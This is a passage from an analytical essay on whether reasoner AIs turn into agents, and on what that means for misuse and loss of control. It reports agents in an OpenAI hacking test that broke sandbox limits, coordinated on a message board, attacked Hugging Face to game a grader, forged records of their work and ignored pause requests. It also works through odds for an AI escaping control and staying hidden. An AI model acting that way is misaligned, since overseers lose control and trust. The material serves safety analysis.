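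In March 2023 a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that put GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. It became famous within weeks, but users found that it usually repeated itself, lost track of what it had done or strayed from the goal. Many people concluded that agents were much further off than the excitement had suggested.

Today's scaffolds use the same loop with better record-keeping and more checks. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, describes one called Albert, which tries to discover the laws of an unfamiliar system. One part makes initial observations with laboratory tools. Another reads the record and proposes several hypotheses, with experiments to test them. A third picks the most useful hypothesis to test next or decides to stop. Each part answers a fairly limited question, much as Drexler's services would, but together they carry out a research project. Vector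 Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes another system, which goes from an idea to a finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop, which is easier than passing at the main conference.

Better scaffolds explain only part of the change since AutoGPT. Even in a scaffold, GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of only 3.5 minutes when METR measured it, so most of the goals people gave AutoGPT were far too long for the model. GPT-4 itself seems to have lacked much of the ability needed for long tasks, contrary to what Aschenbrenner's word "unhobbling" suggests.

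Keeping a reasoner from becoming an agent is harder now that models can work well in a loop, in which a program sends the model the same goal again and again with a growing record. The software for this loop was already free when AutoGPT failed, and it still is. A company that runs a model on its own computers could look for customers who use the model this way and refuse to serve them. If it published the weights, it would lose that control, and other people could also train the model further on long tasks.

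### Cutting a project into pieces

According to one argument, agency hardly needs to improve. If a model can reliably do 20 minutes of work, an orchestrator (a program or another copy of the model) could cut any project into 20-minute pieces and hand them out.

Cutting alone achieves nothing if errors come at a constant rate. Under the constant hazard described earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of H completes a project of length T with probability 0.5^(T/H). If the orchestrator cuts the project into k equal pieces and all of them must succeed, the chance is

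(0.5^(T/(kH)))ᵏ = 0.5^(T/H)

The k cancels, so a hundred pieces are exactly as risky as one long run.

METR's flatter curves make dividing a task look even worse. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about one eleventh of its 50% horizon. If an orchestrator cut a task at the 50% horizon into 11 pieces, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the model would complete them all about 9% of the time. The real rate would be higher, because pieces of one project tend to need similar skills, and a model that can do the first can probably do the rest. But the calculation shows that nobody can read a divided project's success rate off a chart of separate tasks.

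Dividing a task also helps because a fresh copy of the model doesn't see the earlier mistakes that can lead it into further ones. More importantly, the orchestrator can check each piece and have another copy redo any that fail, which made the port of Bun possible. Sumner's port was also easy to divide because the old program already consisted of 1,448 files.

Most research doesn't come with a list of steps set in advance, since the result of one experiment determines the next. This doesn't rule out using the loop, which needs only the next action each time. But the orchestrator still has to specify that action well, and somebody has to notice if the result is wrong.

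In biology, it is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and program search, where a system can check a huge number of candidates at almost no cost. A biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. If a piece of code fails, an orchestrator can start five more attempts the same morning. If each attempt is a three-month experiment, five attempts take 15 months one after another, and the results may still be ambiguous.

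Work that depends on unwritten knowledge, such as Patel's video editing, is also hard to divide. Splitting it into smaller pieces would add to the difficulty, because each newcomer would need the same explanation.

The orchestrator also makes a long chain of decisions, and its mistakes add up too. Dividing the work still helps if a project has 10,000 steps but needs only 200 decisions about what to do next, and the copies doing the work can check most of the steps. So an orchestrator lets a model with modest long-horizon agency complete much longer projects, but it doesn't remove the need for that agency. A person can supply the agency the model lacks. Zitnik would have scientists choose the experiments, while AI keeps track of which result bears on which hypothesis.

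### Why buyers want agents

Requiring human approval slows a project down. Suppose a project takes nine hours of work and one hour of human approval. If a model does the work 100 times faster, the project takes about 65 minutes, and approval accounts for 60 of them. A still faster model would hardly help, but removing the approval would cut the total to under six minutes. Gwern makes this argument in general terms and adds that customers want results. For example, a driver wants to reach her destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there.

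An AI that plans well might even recommend that its owner make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources. If a shopkeeper asks a brilliant adviser how to run her shop more cheaply, an honest answer may be to let the adviser run it.

AI companies have so far followed Gwern more than Drexler. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio concedes that most leading AI companies are still pursuing autonomous agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs. Drexler could answer that firms have mostly delegated tasks and kept the strategic decisions. That is true of OpenAI, whose researchers still considered themselves better than agents at choosing what to investigate. But even a cautious firm will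 have a reason to delegate more if approval is slow and the agent rarely makes serious mistakes.

This pressure acts on the industry as a whole, but one organisation could still build a reasoner and keep it limited. A charity or a government, for example, wouldn't have to match anyone's sales. But its system would exist alongside other developers' agents, which is one reason LawZero wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for such agents.

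### A reasoner as a tool for building agents

A reasoner could also help people build the agency it lacks. Researchers could ask it why agents lose track of their goals, how a model might store what it learns, or which training tasks would teach a model to recover from mistakes. They would run the experiments and give the reasoner the results, so it would never have to work alone for more than a few hours.

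Drexler expected AI services to speed up AI research in this way, and the people who built GPT-6 Astra have already credited a coding agent with some of the ideas behind it. How much a reasoner would shorten the gap depends on what is missing. If agents need a better way to store memories, a brilliant adviser might find one quickly. But if they need records of how thousands of projects turned out after a year, somebody still has to wait a year and collect them, however good the adviser is. Experiments on large models also need computing power, which may be scarcer than ideas.

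### What each side would have to show

Those who think separation can last need a working example. A developer would have to train a model that reasons as well as the best specialists in many fields, give it no practice on long tasks, and let outsiders try to turn it into an agent with the best scaffolds they can build. If the model still failed at week-long projects after a year of these attempts, the engineering claim would look strong. LawZero would also have to show that a Scientist AI can reason as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, since neither of its two main papers reports a trained system.

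Good sales of agents wouldn't be enough evidence that separation is unstable. The same experiment would support that view if the model became good at long projects, including ones without automatic checks, as soon as somebody put it in a loop. Testing Gwern's argument about intelligence also requires comparing two models with the same computing budget, only one of which learns to pursue goals over long periods. If that model reasoned much better about self-contained problems, developers who wanted the best reasoner would have to build an agent.

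Today's leading models can't show whether a reasoner can be kept from becoming an agent, because their developers trained them to be both. Withholding a scaffold protects very little once a model can use one well. Keeping the model from learning to use one might work for longer, but the developer would have to give up some of the training that makes models good at hard problems, and nobody has yet shown how much that would weaken their reasoning.

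## What serious misuse needs from the model

A model that reasons brilliantly but that nobody could turn into an agent might still be enough for serious misuse, because a malicious person could supply the goal and the persistence, and carry out the actions himself.

The argument assumes that malicious people mostly lack answers, but many lack skill, money or steady hands, which answers can't supply. It also assumes that they have long-horizon agency themselves. Many people with terrible intentions never finish a project of any kind, and a model that only answers questions does nothing until they ask.

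### The parts of a harmful project

A forger who wants to sell a fake as the work of a famous dead painter needs knowledge, such as which pigments the painter used, and a plan that covers what to paint, whom to approach and how to explain where the picture has been. He also needs the practical skill to imitate the painter's style. Execution takes months, and he has to deal with setbacks such as a cracked canvas or a dealer who stops replying. Upkeep comes after the sale, when he has to defend his story through years of questions from experts and the buyer's heirs.

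A model that only answers questions can supply most of the knowledge a forger needs. It can also write the plan and revise it when something goes wrong, provided he notices the problem and describes it properly. It can explain brushwork, and good advice may save him a few wasted months, but he still has to practise and do the work himself. During upkeep, it can help him answer an awkward letter, but it can't catch a contradiction between two of his stories unless he shows it both.

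Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task. If the task were forging an old painting, a skilled painter who knew nothing about old pigments would get a lot of uplift from the model, but a clumsy painter could get the same answers and still produce an obvious fake.

An agent could also take over execution and upkeep, as long as the work happens on a computer. Most of the work of making a biological weapon happens in a laboratory, while an attacker can persuade strangers or break into a network from a computer. How much a model's agency adds to the risk should therefore depend heavily on the kind of harm.

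### Amateurs in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. The leading models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests involve no hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested amateurs in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

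The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The study tests the argument directly because the participants supplied the persistence and manual work, while the models only answered questions.

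Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core of the process. That difference is too small to show whether models helped or hurt. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would succeed.

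Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no uplift, but a tripling is unlikely. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without completed the step. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

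Participants apparently needed other help more than the models' answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows the hand movements. On the cell-growing task, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. On another task, model users requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong technical details. By the last week, people with models had a lower opinion of them than at the start, while people without them had become more confident that a model would have helped.

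The trial used models from mid-2025, mainly OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 arriving only in the later weeks. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes about details, but they still couldn't do the physical lab work. A real plotter would have to find a laboratory and buy the materials, which the trial provided, but wouldn't be limited to four hours a day or barred from studying at home and asking others for help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

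### What an expert can do with an answer

Anthropic reached a more worrying judgement in its June 2026 system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's judgements about its own model, so they deserve less confidence than a public trial. But they don't conflict with the trial, because an expert team may gain far more from a model than an amateur does.

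Part of the reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that an expert knows what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete. An expert can also carry out a correct answer, which affects how much a model helps. Suppose a project succeeds only if somebody finds the right method and performs it properly. An amateur has a 20% chance of finding the method and a 5% chance of performing it, or 1% overall. A model that raises the chance of finding it to 80% raises the amateur's overall chance to 4%. An expert team starts with a 50% chance of finding the method and a 90% chance of performing it, or 45% overall. If the model raises the team's chance of finding it to 90%, the overall chance becomes 81%.

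The model added 36 percentage points to the team's chance of success and only three to the amateur's, even though it quadrupled the amateur's chance and less than doubled the team's. In a trial with 77 people in each group, the amateur's rise from 1% to 4% would mean about three successes instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck.

Experts gain little from the model where they already know the answer. Genius-level reasoning should help them most when the whole team is stuck on a hard problem, which is more likely if they are trying to make something new. Even then, the model can only propose a solution, and the team has to test it. Zitnik's contrast between biology and mathematics suggests that testing may take months and give an ambiguous result.

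There are also far fewer expert teams than amateurs, and those that work for governments have superiors who may restrain them. Modest uplift for a very large number of amateurs could therefore matter more than large uplift for a few teams. The trial makes it look unlikely that mid-2025 chatbots give amateurs large uplift, but it can't rule out modest uplift.

### When the conversation is the whole job

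Persuasion doesn't require a laboratory, and a good enough conversation may be all a swindler needs to change a stranger's mind or get her to give away money. A chatbot can supply that conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. The best-prepared human group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

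In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The policy conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, so they required almost no long-horizon agency. They may not have required outstanding reasoning either. A model typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against them. The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims seems to have won people over, and people largely couldn't tell accurate claims from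 inaccurate ones. A swindler could use a model that wins arguments this way even if it never solved a hard problem.

But a single conversation rarely does serious harm. Someone who wants to swing an election has to reach many people. The participants here were volunteers earning about £12 an hour, and real strangers might not stay for 14 minutes. The platforms those strangers use also try to keep out fake accounts. The campaigner or ordinary software has to get past these obstacles. After that, he can run thousands of conversations at once without a better agent, because none of them depends on the others.

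The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was anyone's effect on donations. A campaigner would have to talk to people just before they voted or keep going back to them. A fraud that depends on months of growing trust would take even more work to maintain, since the model would have to remember what it had promised to whom. Short conversations between strangers don't show whether models are good at that.

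### Cyber attack

An attack on a company's network can take dozens of steps, each depending on earlier ones and all done on a computer. A model that only answers questions can write an attack program, but a person then has to run it, copy the result back and ask what to do next. An agent does all of this itself, often faster than a person could read the output.

Attackers were already using agents this way in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

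People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as going from examining a network to attacking it. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. If he spent ten minutes on every four-hour stretch, he could supervise about two dozen intrusions at a time. Separate software kept track of each attack and divided it into small technical tasks, which looked innocent on their own. So the people and their software supplied some of the agency, and the model supplied the rest in stretches of a few hours.

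The faults that would make the model a poor employee also hindered the attackers. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. These errors slowed the group down but didn't stop the break-ins, and Anthropic calls them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks without human help, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 on a range called The Last Ones, where taking over a company's network requires 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. *How fast is autonomous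 AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be luck. But the newer version also solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on various cyber tests. AISI's figures support them, since GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional, but it also means two companies had models that could finish the range.

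Those networks were weakly defended, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and deliberately left no way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

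AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a range that AISI had spent five months preparing. That must have been one of its quicker runs, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Working alone for 15 hours on an unfamiliar problem takes considerable long-horizon agency. But the agent could easily tell whether it had succeeded, as in the software projects that models finish alone.

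The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Because of a setup mistake, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without passwords. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

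Models still often fail to hack real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, set challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 30% of the medium ones.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its results can't show how much autonomy adds to what a skilled person could do by asking a model questions. The clearest advantage is in labour, because a model that does fifteen hours of expert work for $168 would let a small group attack many more organisations than its members could handle themselves.

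### One success may be enough

An employer wants nearly every piece of work done properly, but an attacker may only need one attempt to succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then in k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts. At that rate, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, but a worker who completed each assignment 30% of the time would complete ten in a row only about six times in a million. The same model could therefore be far too unreliable to employ and still be very dangerous in an attack that has to succeed only once.

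The 30% is uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

Retrying works much less well if failures have a common cause. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half, because those require something it can't do. Its average is still 30%, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen network give only a 50% chance of success. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and more attempts might never have helped. On The Last Ones, more attempts could help, because the same model beat the same network on some attempts but not others.

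An attacker who doesn't mind whom he robs can get round this by switching targets. If he had an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations, he would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one, and would get into three on average. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry can't switch targets.

Attempts also have to be cheap. Ten runs at $168 would cost $1,680, which hardly matters to a criminal group, but each failure may also alert the victim. Suppose a failed attempt gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise he tries again until he either succeeds or gets caught:

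chance of eventual success = p / (p + d(1 − p))

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success per attempt and keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught. His overall chance of success is 81% if one failure in ten gets him caught, 46% if half do, and 30% if every failure does. In a well-monitored network, then, an attacker needs some of the consistency that an employer wants. Defenders can also learn from a failed attack and fix the weakness it targeted, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed.

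The company that runs the model may notice too. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 espionage campaign because of its length and intensity, and banned the accounts. A group that ran a model on its own computers would not face that risk. In 2025, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed, although AISI could not say whether these models would match the latest jumps in ability.

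Finally, the attacker has to be able to tell whether he has succeeded. He can test a stolen password by trying it, but in biology he may need weeks to learn that he has failed, and he may never learn why. Hong and colleagues allowed their participants unlimited attempts at every task, and about 94% still did not complete the core of the process in eight weeks. Some of the work took days, and an amateur's attempts aren't independent if he keeps repeating a mistake he doesn't understand.

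## Whether loss of control requires long-horizon agency

A person who uses a model for fraud can supply the purpose and patience the model lacks. In a loss of control, nobody does this deliberately, so the obvious source of persistence is the model itself, though the people and institutions around it may supply some without meaning to.

### Why a planner might resist

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out the usual argument as six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

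1. Developers will be able to build, at a price they can afford, systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
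5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the first premise at about 65% and the probability that all the premises are true at about 5%. A year later, he had raised the second estimate to over 10%.

A system has advanced capability if it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough for it to predict what it could do with more computing power, or what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

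The danger comes from combining the three. A wrecked nuclear plant can contaminate a region, but nothing directs the contamination to spread. A capable planner whose objective differs from its owners' has a reason to keep running and to gather money and computers, because these help with almost any objective. A translation program with no plan for the next document has no such reason to avoid being switched off between documents. Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and won't defend that power when people intervene, so they should be able to notice and correct the problem in time.

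None of this strictly requires long-horizon agency. Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as an agentic planner, though its plans end with the game. He also counts a system that can only answer questions, if it plans its answers to achieve an objective. He doesn't count a system that writes an excellent business plan on request but has no objective of its own.

Long-horizon agency matters at the fifth premise, because the loss of power has to be permanent. A system that seized a country's electricity grid for an afternoon would cause a crisis. But to keep the grid, it would have to deal with engineers, police and its own mistakes for as long as people kept trying to take it back. It could avoid that work only if its first move left nobody able to respond.

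Ability alone isn't enough to cause loss of control either. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that loss of control becomes more likely if systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

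### Advice that people follow

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have written about oracles, AI systems confined to answering questions. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, and it may not need a long plan to do so.

Suppose a bank's customers follow an oracle's forecasts. If the oracle forecasts a 5% chance that the bank will fail, they leave their money in, and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it forecasts 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. That error averages 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one, so a developer who trained the oracle on how its published forecasts turned out would reward it for starting the panic. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to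 remove this incentive.

The bank's customers would suffer, but people would still be in control, because the oracle's owners could stop publishing its forecasts. To steer people for years, an oracle would have to coordinate its answers. For example, it might discredit an auditor in March and recommend a more trusting one in June. An oracle that could keep this up would have long-horizon agency, even if it could act only through its readers. Models can already out-argue champion debaters in a short chat, but their effect on people's views mostly fades within months.

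The other possibility is that readers have committed to following the answers, whatever they are. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with several systems, none of which plans strategically. One proposes plans, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the goal of making the company rich, though none of them does so alone. A person could do one of these jobs and act as a check on the rest, but her presence makes little difference if she approves everything.

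The oracle route therefore still involves agency. Either the oracle has it, or the company supplies it by acting on each answer and then asking for the next one.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society's main systems through small improvements in AI and ordinary incentives. This would not require an openly hostile AI system or any single breakthrough.

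*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way people could lose control to AI. AI becomes capable enough for wide use, employers replace people with it, and eventually people can't earn enough to meet basic needs. No single actor or event is responsible. Suppose a hospital hands over to AI each year a tenth of the decisions its staff still make. After 20 years the staff make only about 12% of the decisions they used to make, but they didn't lose control in any particular year.

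This version requires models with a lot of agency. An employer can't dismiss everybody until AI can do more or less whole jobs, including the parts nobody has written down. The employer might reorganize the work so that a few people with good tools replace many, but those few would still supply the agency.

Loss of control through decisions requires much less long-horizon agency. A benefits office could follow a model's verdict on every claim, even if the model reads one file at a time and forgets it afterwards. The office provides the continuity by sending files every day and paying or refusing claimants. After ten years, the staff might no longer know how to judge a claim, so nobody would get paid if the model were switched off. This would meet only half of the usual definition of loss of control. People could not readily correct the system, but it would not be acting against human direction,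 because it would be doing exactly what the office asked.

The gradual route may also be a poor example of danger from models that never acquire agency. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress continues for the decades a slow decline might take, models will probably learn to work alone for long periods well before the decline is complete.

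### What happened at Hugging Face

A third route needs only many short runs. Each agent works for a limited time, leaves its results in a shared place and stops. Other agents then continue from those results. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did this without permission.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure their full ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In the test, ExploitGym, agents attack software with a known flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some were broken because the flaw could not be exploited.

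Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help in their shared system for installing software, and others found it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the system as a message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

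The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's technical report describes them running their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloading four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there.

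All this effort achieved nothing for the agents. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any task, but they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could get round this check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include one.

### A group with a longer memory than its members

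The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent about ten hours later. The new agent became a manager and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents' runs and found that nine had received work traceable to this manager. Some agents that had almost used up their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result.

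METR thinks the group reached some results that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time. It also admits it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

A large group can keep a project going even if its members are unreliable. If each agent that reads a note has a 1 in 20 chance of taking up the work, and 100 agents read it independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will continue. Hacking suits this way of working because a capable newcomer can continue from good notes.

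So the project could outlast any one run, but that doesn't show that agency was unnecessary. The shared record served as a memory and the managing agents as an orchestrator. Many individual agents were also very persistent. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to persist and to work with other agents. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

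The incident is better evidence that models can take a large unauthorised action before they are as competent as an employee. A junior researcher with a broken assignment would normally tell her manager. These agents kept going for days, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Three months later, Epoch AI found that newer models still didn't meet its standard for staff.

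Anthropic and Meta were affected as well as OpenAI. Both have said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

How far these results apply elsewhere depends on the test conditions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions that its customers get, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Some agents in the original runs refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR's account is also limited because its investigators had six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

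### Why it ended

The attack on Hugging Face slowed sharply on 12 July, after a large share of the runs stopped at once, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It then began shutting down the tests, and within days it had locked away the main model's weights.

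People therefore regained control, though slowly. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. Their aim was a good score, so they had no obvious use for power after the test was over. They also put little effort into fooling people. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but the forgeries it found were small trials aimed at the automatic grader. METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

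The ending is less reassuring because the earlier agents' work was still usable after they had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, which had no part in the original attack, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

A few months earlier, METR had examined a similar danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR thought the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to keep one running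 through a serious investigation, but expected the danger to grow within months.

### How many attempts a model gets

An unreliable model can still be useful to a human attacker, who can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. A model that tries to escape control may not get a second attempt. If people notice the first one, they can shut down every copy, since the developer usually has them all, then repair the weakness and train the next model differently.

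Staying hidden is even more demanding than getting out, because the system has to succeed every day. If the chance of detection is d per day and the days are independent, then over T days

chance of staying hidden = (1 − d)ᵀ

A system with a 1% chance of being detected each day would have about one chance in 40 of going undetected for a year. To have a 90% chance, it would have to keep the daily risk below about one in 3,500. Making only one mistake every hundred days would be excellent for an employee, but that rate would soon expose a system trying to avoid detection.

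A group of agents is less likely to keep a secret than a single agent. Suppose each agent has a one in 100,000 chance per day of giving the secret away. A single agent would almost certainly keep it for a year, but a group of 700 would have only about an 8% chance of doing so. Being numerous helped the agents at OpenAI get into Hugging Face, but it would have made secrecy harder if they had needed it.

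So lasting loss of control seems to require the reliability that models lack as employees, though misuse often doesn't. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that people notice a failed attempt and respond.

At OpenAI, an agent first tried to get around the internet restrictions on 8 May and failed, with no consequences. By 26 May agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the security team took the affected system offline, which also wiped the board. Tests resumed two days later, and agents had built a new board by the following day.

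Under monitoring that weak, a model gets almost as many attempts as a criminal does. If people acted on only one failure in 50, a plan with a 5% chance of success per attempt would eventually succeed 72% of the time, by the earlier retry calculation. Models also get practice during training. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised contact between agents became more serious during the training that led to the main model, partly because the training sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

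These repeated attempts help a model escape much more than they help it stay out, because it can practise breaking out of a test many times in an afternoon but can't practise hiding from a suspicious company for a year in the same way. Weak monitoring can make up for this lack of practice, since a system nobody is looking for doesn't have to hide very well. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

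### Autonomy as a warning line

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a threshold for AI research that was close to the idea of a drop-in employee. A model crossed it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it caused "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which roughly means much faster progress in AI.

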